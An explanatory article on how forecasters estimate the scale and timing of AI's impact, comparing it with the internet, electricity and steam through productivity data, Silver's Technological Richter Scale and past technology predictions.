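# Could AI Bring a Step Change as Large as the Internet or Larger? How Its Scale and Timing Are Forecast

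## What exactly is being forecast?

Economists, computer scientists, historians and professional forecasters estimate how much AI will change what people and economies can do, and how long the change will take. Some expect a change about as large as the one the internet brought. Others expect one closer in size to those brought by electricity or the Industrial Revolution, the shift to mechanised manufacturing that began in eighteenth-century Britain and started a rise in living standards that continues today. Estimates of how long it will take range from a few years to many decades.

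The larger forecasts rest on the claim that AI will greatly increase global intelligence, meaning the total useful cognitive work (research, design, writing, planning, programming) that people and machines do. On this view, the increase will be big enough to cause a step change, which is a lasting jump in what a society can do that is large compared with the earlier trend. Whether the jump would be good or bad is a separate question.

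### Capability, cognitive work and social change

"A transformative increase in intelligence" can mean that the best AI systems become far more capable, that the world gets far more thinking done, or that society and the economy become very different. People switch between these meanings without noticing, which causes a fair amount of the disagreement.

Capability is what the best existing system can do, regardless of who has access to it. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and related terms. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level.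 A stricter definition requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. The first system to meet this stricter definition could arrive years after the first to meet OpenAI's.

The total amount of cognitive work AI does depends on its capability, its price, how many copies can run at once, and how much work people hand over to it. A mediocre translation system that costs almost nothing can add more than a system that is as good as the best chemist alive but costs a million dollars per answer. Some forecasters therefore include price in their milestones. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which describes a monthly survey of AI experts, counts a capability as achieved only if a system exercises it reliably and for no more than a human professional's pay.

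Cognitive work has no agreed unit, and the obvious substitutes, such as hours of AI use, are poor. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the coding tools of early 2025 than without them, but believed they had been 20% faster. Newer tools may well give a different result, but the trial still shows how such measures can mislead, because a survey of those programmers would have recorded many hours of AI use and a substantial gain when they were getting less done.

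Most people ultimately care about social and economic change, including changes in productivity, jobs, daily life, and the balance of power between countries. These changes require AI to be capable and in use, and then require the rest of society to reorganize around it.

Sarma and colleagues turn much the same distinction into a sequence of three dated stages. "Capability existence" is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. "Operational deployment" is when that ability becomes part of widely used products and workflows. "Societal transformation onset" is when the effects on productivity, labour markets or national security become measurable at a significant scale. The middle stage matches the middle of the three meanings only loosely, because the amount of cognitive work AI does can keep growing for decades after the date of deployment.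 A laboratory could also use its best system for its own research before selling it to anyone, so the system could do a lot of cognitive work before deployment in RAND's sense began.

Suppose a computer scientist and an economist both expect AGI in 2030 but disagree by twenty years about when it will have large effects on employment. The computer scientist expects those effects in 2035. She thinks firms will adopt AGI within two or three years, because software spreads over the internet and a very capable system can help with its own installation. The economist expects them in 2055, because he thinks adoption will be slower in places like hospitals, courts and building sites. Somebody has to settle who is liable for mistakes, regulators have to approve new procedures, and managers have to redesign jobs around a machine that can do half of each one.

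Forecasts that seem to conflict are sometimes compatible. In RAND's example, a researcher predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist predicts "no major labor impact until 2045", and both turn out to be right.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) brings together two teams that had published rival accounts of the future that April. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade. The *AI as Normal Technology* team expects gradual, year-on-year growth like that from earlier technologies, with the large effects arriving "on the timescale of decades" (quoted from their essay in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). Much of the disagreement is about how fast society can absorb the technology, but the *AI 2027* team also expects progress in capability to speed up sharply once AI systems automate AI research.

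The wording of a question alone can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap partly by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation looks doubtful, because respondents were told in both cases to consider feasibility, not adoption. It seems more likely that researchers from the same pool gave such different dates for nearly the same achievement because one question was about tasks and the other about occupations.

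### The Technological Richter Scale

So much for what changes. To say how much it changes, many forecasters now use a ranking that Nate Silver, the American statistician known for his election forecasts, proposed in his book *On the Edge* (2024). His Technological Richter Scale has ten levels. The bottom half runs from a half-formed thought in the shower up to a leading brand of windscreen wiper, and AI is well past all that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes Silver's descriptions of the upper levels, which come to this:

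| Level | What an invention at this level does | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Makes the short list for technology of the year; disrupts its own field, with some ripples beyond it | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | Ranks among the leading inventions of the decade; measurably affects everyday life | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | Is a candidate for technology of the century; disrupts society broadly | Cars, electricity, the internet |
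| 9 | Changes the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Opens a new epoch for the planet as well as for humanity | AI taking over humanity's dominant position on Earth |

Murphy and colleagues presented the scale to their expert panel. They label level 9 "technology of the millennium" and add the Industrial Revolution to its examples. For level 10, they give the rise of humans as an example.

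Silver borrows two rules from earthquakes. Each level has ten times the impact of the level below, and inventions at each level turn up a tenth as often. (The analogy is slightly off. One step in earthquake magnitude means ten times the shaking but about 32 times the energy. Nothing in the technological version depends on this.)

Taken literally, the rules imply that a typical millennium would produce ten inventions at level 8 and one at level 9, and that the ten together would matter exactly as much as the one. They also mean that an average level can hide large differences in expected impact. Suppose one forecaster is certain that AI will be an 8, and another sees an even chance of a 7 or a 9. Both have an average level of 8. But if an 8 counts as 100 units of impact, a 7 counts as 10 and a 9 as 1,000, so the second forecaster expects 505 units, about five times as much. An average level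 such as the 8.06 among experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) therefore doesn't show how much probability the experts put on 9 and 10, which is most of what a reader would want to know.

A lot of the scale is arbitrary. There is no unit of impact, so Silver places inventions by judgement, and others would place some of them differently. Mowshowitz objects to rating blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in the 7s when the microwave oven gets a 6, and he thinks credit cards could be an 8. Electricity and the internet share a level, but electricity easily beat the internet in a poll of his readers. *The 50 Greatest Breakthroughs Since the Wheel*, a panel's ranking in The Atlantic, put the printing press first and the internet ninth. That order fits Silver's, but it doesn't show whether the gap between the two inventions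 is twofold or tenfold.

Silver also judges technologies by different standards. He rates cars and electricity by their actual effects, but nuclear weapons by their potential, since they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. The ratings cover different lengths of time, too. Electricity's 8 reflects well over a century of use, while the expert panel had to rate AI's impact as of the end of 2040. Electricity would have scored lower at a comparable age.

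The frequency rule is no better. It implies one level-9 event per thousand years, but two of Silver's own examples, the printing press and nuclear weapons, fall within the last six centuries. So does the Industrial Revolution, which Murphy and colleagues added.

Despite these faults, the scale is useful because people who use it have to say which comparison they have in mind. A sceptic who thinks AI will be "only internet big", in Mowshowitz's phrase, is predicting an 8, which is still one of the largest technological changes in living memory. Somebody who predicts a 9 expects AI to change the character of the whole century.

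### General-purpose technologies and productivity

Economists call a technology general-purpose if most of the economy comes to use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) bases its case for expecting large effects from AI on these properties. The standard examples are steam power, electricity, and information and communication technology, which Kishtainy (2025) compares with AI in *A New Industrial Revolution?* He thinks AI probably belongs with them, and that it may also be a new method of invention, a tool for making discoveries as well as a discovery.

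The label "transformative AI" describes the breadth of a change, not its size or speed. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) separates breadth (how many parts of life a change touches) from extremity (how large the change is compared with what came before) and defines three levels of AI impact. "Narrowly transformative" AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI would change most important parts of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would change the long-run trends in human welfare and progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The paper argues that electricity and the internal combustion engine did not do this on their own.

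Nuclear weapons are thus in the lowest grade here but near the top of Silver's scale, so a technology's rank depends heavily on whether the judge considers its breadth or the worst that could happen. The meaning of "transformative" also varies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use it for a change about as large as electricity, which is about an 8 on Silver's scale. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016, meant a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is a 9 or more.

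They find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever produced change on the scale of the top grade. Clusters of technologies have, probably together with other changes in society. This may matter less for AI than it seems, since "AI" is a name for a cluster that includes language processing, computer vision and robot learning.

The usual measure of technology's contribution to growth is total factor productivity: output per unit of labour and capital combined. An economy can grow just by adding workers and machines, and economists want to know what is left once they subtract that. So they compute a remainder:

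growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − *a* × growth in capital − (1 − *a*) × growth in labour

Here *a* is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, often about a third. If output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, the remainder is 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3%.

Total factor productivity is a remainder, so it includes everything nobody measured, including better management and statistical error. It also misses most of the value users get from free web search, which isn't counted in output because the service has no price. A boom in data-centre construction raises output and capital together, so AI could increase economic growth for several years while total factor productivity barely changed.

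### What a growth rate adds up to

Forecasts of economic effects usually come as annual growth rates, and small differences in these rates compound over time. An economy that grows at rate *g* for *t* years becomes (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting size.

| Annual growth | Size after 25 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | about 1.9 times | 28 years |
| 3.5% | about 2.4 times | 20 years |
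| 30% | about 700 times | 2.6 years |

If annual growth rose from 2.5% to 3.5%, the economy would be about 27% larger after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. That would be a substantial gain, but most people would still find the world familiar. With 30% growth, the economy would be roughly 380 times larger than with 2.5% growth, and it is hard to picture what that output would consist of.

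How long the extra growth lasts matters as much as its rate. A technology that raises output by 10% over a decade and then stops adding to it increases annual growth by about one percentage point for ten years, after which growth returns to its earlier rate. One that permanently speeds up invention keeps adding that percentage point every year indefinitely, but the two look identical in the statistics for the first few years.

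Explosive growth means growth many times faster than today's, often 30% a year or more. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often take transformative AI to mean a tenfold acceleration in growth, which would raise 3% growth to 30%. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the term "slow takeoff" can mislead newcomers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

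### Judging a forecast

A reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares the present one, and a base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Silver's frequency rule gives two crude base rates. If level-9 technologies arrive once in a thousand years, the chance that one arrives in any 25-year period is about 2.5%. If level-8 technologies arrive once a century, the chance is about 22%.

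These starting points are shaky. Counting the three level-9 events since about 1450, instead of applying the rule, raises the 2.5% to about 12%. The choice of reference class also matters, because hardly any inventions reach level 8, but most of those that economists already treat as general-purpose technologies do. Honest forecasters can begin from very different numbers simply because they compare AI with different sets of inventions, and no formula can determine which set is right.

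Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events and about seventy happen, she is well calibrated. Checking this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from thousands of people, has a good calibration record on questions that have closed, most of them short-term. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has such a record on the arrival of AGI, and that skill on short-term questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event. The Richter-scale question will not help build such a record, because Murphy and colleagues will never resolve it. They told their panel so in advance, explaining that the question is "inherently subjective".

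## How large was the internet's effect, and who foresaw it?

People who expect relatively modest effects from AI often compare it to the internet, which is at level 8 on Silver's scale. Understanding their prediction requires knowing how large the internet's effects were and how long they took.

### From research network to mass use

The internet grew out of ARPANET, which the US Defense Department started in 1969 to link research computers. For two decades hardly anybody outside universities and laboratories used it or the networks that followed. In 1990 Tim Berners-Lee developed the idea of the World Wide Web and wrote its first code. The government shut down ARPANET that same year, and in 1995 it closed NSFNET, the publicly owned backbone that had replaced it, leaving the internet to private companies. The browser maker Netscape went public in 1995 at $28 a share, and trading opened at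 $70. Elon University, which keeps an archive of early writing about the internet, calls 1990 to 1995 the internet's "awe" stage.

| Year | Milestone | Share of the world's people online |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | First ARPANET links | Effectively none |
| 1995 | End of NSFNET; Netscape's flotation | Under 1% |
| 2000 | Peak of the dot-com boom | About 7% |
| 2007 | First iPhone | About 20% |
| 2019 | More than half the world online | 53.6% |
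| 2026 | More than three-quarters online | 76% |

The 2019 figure appears in Vogels, Rainie and Anderson's *Predicting the Internet* (2020), and the latest one comes from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), which counts 6.3 billion users. These are estimates and can be revised. ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) raised the total for 2024 from 5.5 billion to 5.8 billion. Internet use also varies widely, from 93% of people in high-income countries to 32% in low-income countries.

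The internet took about fifty years to reach half of humanity, counting from ARPANET, or less than twenty-five, counting from 1995. In 2005, about 16% of the world's population was online, compared with two-thirds of American adults. The claim that AI will be "as big as the internet within ten years" is therefore fairly ordinary if it refers to rich countries, but bold if it refers to the whole world.

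Some of the delay came from inadequate infrastructure rather than a lack of ideas. David Clark, an MIT researcher who helped build the internet, told Vogels and colleagues that engineers could already stream video over it in the mid-1980s. The network didn't yet have enough capacity to make this a commercial product.

### What happened to productivity

Nobody has a clean estimate of the internet's own effect on the economy. Economists usually measure information technology (IT) as a whole, including computers, software and communications equipment. With that caveat, US productivity statistics show a clear but temporary surge. Output per hour in US businesses rose by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, more than twice as fast from 1995 to 2003, and then at roughly the earlier rate again, according to Fernald and Wang's *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth* (2015).

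Eight years of growth at 3% a year instead of 1.5% leave output per hour about 12% above the old trend. This is a reasonable first guess at the measured effect of a level-8 technology in the country that led it. The gain in output was large and lasting, but the faster growth ended, and even at its peak it was far below explosive growth.

To estimate IT's share of the gain, economists use growth accounting, the method behind total factor productivity. It splits the growth of output per hour into parts:

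growth in output per hour = IT's share of income × growth in IT capital per hour + other capital's share of income × growth in other capital per hour + gains from a more skilled workforce + growth in total factor productivity

IT's contribution appears in two places. The first term covers the use of IT. If IT equipment and software earn 6% of national income, and firms increase the amount per hour worked by 15% in a year, the term contributes 0.9 percentage points. Total factor productivity includes the gains from making chips and computers more efficiently, and economists break it down by industry to identify those gains.

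Fernald and Wang find that IT producers made up only about 5% of output but accounted for over half of all total factor productivity growth in the late 1990s. Chip makers were competing to bring out new generations sooner. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013) reports that chip prices fell relative to other prices by about 26% a year from 1974 to 1995, 43% a year from 1996 to 2004, and 26% a year again after that.

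Cheaper equipment encouraged firms to buy more of it. For five decades after the Second World War, growth in capital of all kinds per hour worked added 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points a year to productivity growth. It added 1.3 points a year in 1997–2005 and 0.7 points in 2005–18, according to official figures quoted in Conversable Economist's *The US Productivity Slowdown After 2005* (2021).

The accounting may well understate IT's contribution. A retailer that reorganises its warehouses around networked computers gets more out of the same staff and equipment, but that gain counts as the retailer's total factor productivity, not as a contribution from IT. By Byrne and colleagues' figures, total factor productivity outside the IT-producing industries grew by 0.14% a year in 1974–95, 0.94% in 1996–2004 and 0.06% in 2005–12. The timing suggests that IT had a lot to do with the faster growth, as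 does Fernald and Wang's finding that industries which use IT intensively, including wholesale trade and telecommunications, made an unusually large contribution in the early 2000s. But some of the later gains probably came from ordinary cost-cutting after profits fell, and there is no agreed way to work out how much of the 0.94% came from IT.

### Why the surge faded

Productivity growth slowed several years before the financial crisis, so the crisis does not explain why the slowdown began. Fernald and Wang find that the slowdown was concentrated in the industries that produced IT or used it intensively. They attribute this to firms having already made the big changes. By the early 2000s, retailers had largely reorganised around computers, and later improvements were smaller.

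Industry figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics fit this account. Computer and electronics makers, retailers and wholesalers together added 0.85 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth in 1997–2005, but only 0.08 points in 2005–18. Some of the fall in computer-making, however, occurred because much of the manufacturing moved abroad. Byrne and colleagues report that the share of US business output from making computers, communications equipment and chips fell by more than 70% from its peak in 2000.

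IT still added 0.64 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2004 to 2012, over a third of the total and only slightly less than before 1995. The 12% estimate covers only the surge above trend, so it leaves out this steadier contribution.

None of this fully explains why growth slowed. Sprague's industry-by-industry study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The U.S. productivity slowdown* (2021), still called the slowdown "the most profound economic mystery" of the period (quoted in Conversable Economist). Slower growth in capital per hour explains 34% of it. Most of the rest is in total factor productivity, which economists measure as the output growth that measured inputs don't account for.

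### What output figures miss

One possible explanation is that growth continued in a form the statistics don't capture, because so many online services are free. Economists estimate the value of these services by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give one up. In 2019 Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers reported such experiments with large samples of Americans. The median user wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, about $8,400 to go without email, and about $320 to go without social media.

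Adding these sums to national output would be a mistake. Most of the choices were hypothetical. More importantly, output figures count goods at the price people pay, and people would demand far more than that to give up running water or antibiotics. A fairer test is whether the uncounted value grew fast enough after 2004 to make up for the slowdown. The economist Chad Syverson concluded in 2017 that it had not, because the estimates available then fell far short of the missing output. The higher values from 2019 make his conclusion less certain, although search and email were already popular before the slowdown began.

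The 12% mismeasures the internet's effect because it leaves out most of the value of free services and includes a lot of progress in chip-making that would have happened without the web.

### Forecasts from the 1960s

In 1968, a year before ARPANET's first link, J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor published the essay *The Computer as a Communication Device*. Both men had run the Defense Department office that paid for much of America's computing research. They predicted that within a few years people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face. They also expected online communities to form around common interests instead of location, and they worried that access might become a privilege that widened existing inequalities.

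This described what people would do with networked computers remarkably well, but the timing was poor, since "a few years" turned out to be about a quarter of a century for most people. Their social predictions were even more optimistic. They expected online life to be happier and unemployment to disappear because debugging software would keep everyone busy, though they may have been half joking. Taylor was also getting ARPANET started at the time, so the essay was partly a plan, and people usually find it easier to predict a technology they are funding.

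Experts polled by the RAND Corporation in 1964 predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" for retrieving information would come into use between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that looked into the record of long-range forecasts, uses this as an example of a prediction nobody can score. If "wide access" means thousands of people, the forecast came true comfortably within the window. If it means millions, it probably came true a few years late, and if it means billions, it was at least a decade late. It is also unclear whether the internet counts as "central", because its data sits on a huge number of separate machines.

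### Enthusiasts and sceptics in the 1990s

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* contains more than 4,200 predictions, made by about a thousand people between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor at the university, compiled it in 2003 with the help of 65 undergraduates. The team listed 200 internet personalities, searched for their names in books and newspaper databases, and recorded any predictions they found, including those by people not on the list.

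The compilers did not mark the predictions in this collection right or wrong because they thought it was too soon to judge most of them. Any overall score would also be hard to interpret, because the sample consists of whatever the team happened to find in published sources and over-represents people who wrote whole books about the future, such as Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte.

Still, some of the bolder claims are easy to judge now. *Imagining the Internet* (Anderson, 2005) lists things that people expected the internet to eliminate, including books, television, taxes, copyright, big corporations, conventional schools, major cities and the CD. All of these still exist, though the CD has come closest to disappearing, and several of the world's biggest corporations are now internet companies. People tended to predict the direction of change correctly for products that a digital file could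 replace, and to be badly wrong when they applied the same reasoning to institutions.

Most forecasters were favourable, but the sceptics made the more famous mistakes. The astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote in his 1995 book *Silicon Snake Oil*, quoted by Anderson, that "our expectations have become bloated". That fairly describes the forecasts listed above. But Stoll also argued in *Newsweek* that year that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, and he dismissed online shopping. In a December 1995 column, Robert Metcalfe, co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, predicted that the internet would collapse catastrophically in 1996. It did not, and in 1997 he put the column in a blender and ate it in front of an audience.

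Of the sceptical forecasts, the economist Paul Krugman's bears most directly on scale. In a 1998 magazine article, he wrote that the internet's growth would slow drastically because most people have nothing to say to each other. He expected it to be clear by about 2005 that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. The surge in productivity growth was under way when he wrote and had faded by 2005, but no one has credited the fax machine with anything close to doubling productivity growth.

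Investors meanwhile made the opposite error, overestimating the internet's growth, at much greater expense. During the dot-com boom, telecommunications companies and even a US Commerce Department report repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow more than twelvefold in a year and about 2,000-fold in three. Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, researchers at AT&T, found that traffic had grown that fast only briefly, around 1995 and 1996. After that it roughly doubled each year, or grew about eightfold in three years.

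Companies laid more fibre-optic cable than the traffic required. Between March 2000 and October 2002 the Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value, and WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET had helped spread the traffic claim, went bankrupt. Doubling every year still produces a thousandfold increase in a decade. Investors were right that traffic would become enormous, but many lost their money because they expected it too soon.

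### Economists and the productivity surge

Professional economists had better data and less to gain from selling shares, but they failed to predict either the surge in productivity growth or its end. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007) reviewed the forecasts made at the time in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* and concluded that the surge surprised virtually all observers. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, expected productivity to grow by 1.2% a year over the following decade, but four years later it had raised its forecast to 2.7%.

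Bad data partly explain why forecasters missed the boom. The first official estimate of productivity growth in 1996 was 0.8%. Revisions raised it to 1.9% a year later and to 2.7% by 2007. The figures available in early 1997 therefore showed no sign of a boom that, according to later estimates, had already begun. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, correctly speculated in 1996, though with heavy hedging, that computers and telecommunications would raise productivity, possibly before the end of the century.

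Jorgenson and colleagues then forecast productivity growth of about 2.5% a year for the next decade. They saw little evidence that the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s would return. Later data show that it had already returned by the time they published. Productivity growth averaged just over 1.5% from 2004 to 2012, in line with the two decades before the boom.

Better statistical methods wouldn't have helped much in recognizing the late-1990s productivity boom early. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of fast productivity growth. The model clearly identifies the boom when given all the data to 2025. When it was given only the data to 1997, the probabilities were rising but inconclusive, even though the data included revisions that nobody had at the time. The estimates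 for the end of 2025 are similarly mixed, at 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on total factor productivity.

### What experts expected of 2020

The fullest test of forecasts about the internet's wider effects comes from surveys by Elon University and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Between 2005 and 2011 they asked technology experts to react to short scenarios for 2020. In 2020 Vogels and colleagues revisited eight topics, compared the answers with what had happened, and interviewed some of the original respondents. One topic, virtual and augmented reality, had come up in two surveys, so there are nine scenarios to check.

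| Asked in | Scenario for 2020 | Experts' view | What had happened by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Mobile communication is available to anyone, anywhere, at extremely low cost | 56% agreed | 93% of people had 3G coverage or better, but prices ran from $0.88 to $75.20 per gigabyte |
| 2005–06 | English is so indispensable online that it displaces some languages | 57% disagreed | Many languages thrived online; 61% of websites still used English |
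| 2005–06 | Virtual reality makes most people in advanced societies more productive, and addicts many | 56% agreed | Virtual reality had no mass market |
| 2007–08 | Most well-equipped users spend part of their day in virtual or augmented worlds | 55% agreed | Most people did not use them regularly |
| 2007–08 | People are more tolerant, in great part because of the internet | 56% disagreed | Hate groups and polarisation were major concerns |
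| 2007–08 | Few lines divide work from personal time, and that is fine | 56% agreed | Largely true, with a push from the pandemic |
| 2009–10 | The internet has enhanced human intelligence | 81% agreed | No agreed way to tell |
| 2009–10 | Online cooperation has made institutions significantly more efficient and responsive | 72% agreed | Mixed, and slower than expected |
| 2011 | Norms stop technology firms from helping authoritarian governments against their citizens | 51% agreed | Some firms helped governments to censor; others gave dissidents an outlet |

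The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, and the share who agreed with a scenario is not a probability. Many scenarios also combined several claims, which left no good answer for respondents who accepted only some of them. On seven of the nine scenarios, the experts split almost evenly, with majorities of 51% to 57%. They came close to agreement only on intelligence and institutions. They were optimistic about both, and neither forecast has proved very accurate. In two of their clearest successes, on English and tolerance, the majority rejected a prediction of sweeping change.

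The question about intelligence is the closest this record has to a forecast about global intelligence. Nicholas Carr's 2008 article "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" and a rebuttal by the futurist Jamais Cascio inspired it. In the scenario that 81% chose, access to more information makes people smarter, they make better choices, and Carr turns out to be wrong. Only 16% chose the alternative, in which the internet has not enhanced intelligence and may be lowering the IQs of heavy users.

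Neither scenario defined intelligence or gave a way to measure it, and more than fifteen years after the survey, the 81% have been proved neither right nor wrong. The survey had no option for an expert who believed that individuals had become more distracted and no cleverer, but that the world as a whole was getting far more thinking done because scientists could find each other's papers in seconds. Vogels and colleagues cite a 2019 review of research that found some support for both sides, with signs of harm to attention and evidence that the internet lets people go beyond the knowledge they have acquired themselves. Carr told them that the research had broadly vindicated him, and pointed to experiments in which just having a phone present reduced people's working memory. Later attempts to reproduce that effect have had mixed results.

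Cascio thought the debate had been about the wrong thing, because he and other futurists saw the internet as a technology for finding information when it was mainly a way for people to interact. He said he had therefore "entirely missed" its effect on emotion. In his view, he and the others had also assumed that helping marginalised groups find each other was good in itself, and forgot that some groups are marginal because they are harmful.

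Others predicted the direction of change but underestimated its extent. Christine Boese, a digital strategist, correctly predicted more polarisation, but she thought it could escalate only online, where people don't meet face to face, and not in their living rooms. She noted that feeds sorted by algorithm, which she now considers central, were not yet powerful when she made her prediction.

Forecasts of capacity and access were the most accurate, though they were unreliable on details. Louis Nauges, a technology strategist, predicted in 2005–06 that people would mainly use the internet on mobile devices, two years before the first iPhone. He also expected at least a gigabit per second almost everywhere by 2020, which was far too optimistic, and devices with no installed applications, which is nearly the opposite of what happened. Susan Mernit, a former Yahoo executive, underestimated phones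 and never imagined one more powerful than her computer. Access was also easier to predict than use. Networks covered more than 90% of the world's population by 2020, but 3.6 billion people were still offline in 2019, according to the ITU.

Institutions changed much more slowly than networks. In 2009–10 Stephen Downes, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, expected the replacement of industrial-age institutions to be well under way by 2020. In 2020 he said he was surprised at how slowly it had happened. He now thought the process would take twenty or thirty years, and expected another ten to pass before the change was clearly visible.

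## Why did steam, electricity and computers take decades to pay off?

Like the internet, earlier technologies spread faster than they changed institutions. Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, but American factories didn't get most of the benefit until the 1920s, and British industry waited even longer for the benefits of steam. Economic historians have explained these delays in some detail, and much of the disagreement over AI's timing is about whether the same causes still apply.

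### Electricity in the factory

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of a delayed payoff in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), an article about why computers had done so little for productivity. Much of the engineering detail comes from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

A steam-powered factory usually had a single engine, which turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that meant carrying half-finished goods back and forth across the building.

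Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. Many replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way in 1895. The mill could draw its power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor went on as before.

During the 1890s some firms gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Each workshop could face in any direction and shut down without stopping the others. The arrangement typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even the largest saving was less than 1% of those costs.

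The bigger gains came from putting a motor on every machine. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against this except for the largest machines, because the separate motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the whole group. Getting rid of the shafts made the change worthwhile, because firms could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 to 30% with the same machines, floor space and workers. Those reports came from enthusiasts, so they may overstate the typical gain.

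| Year | Electric motors' share of power driving US factory machinery | Output per hour in US manufacturing (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 322 |

Electricity's share of factory power went from almost nothing to half between 1899 and 1919, while output per hour grew by little more than 1% a year. Output per hour then rose by 72% in a decade. An economist looking at the figures in 1919 could reasonably have concluded that electric motors were widely used but had little effect on productivity.

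Firms had good reasons to delay electrifying their factories. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked. A firm that already owns a plant pays only its running costs, so a new plant must be enough of an improvement to justify the full cost of building it. Grid electricity also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914, when large regional power stations began to replace factories' own generators. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms the chance to build new plants, though a few older ones were still using electric motors to turn their shafts in the 1960s.

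Electricity was one of several causes of the 1920s surge in productivity. The First World War and then new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, rose to 50 to 70% above their level a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. Henry Ford's assembly methods were also spreading. David and Wright still give electrification a central role, partly because productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause.

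Ristuccia and Solomou, however, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity bonus from electrification. If they are right, the American case shows how a payoff can come late, but it gives little reason to expect one just because a technology has spread widely.

### Steam and the size of the economy

Steam took about twice as long to pay off. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) uses growth accounting to estimate how much steam engines and railways together added to the growth of British output per worker.

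| Period | From stationary engines | From railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | None | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | None | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam's payoff peaked 80 to 100 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. By then, people had been calling their era the age of steam for decades.

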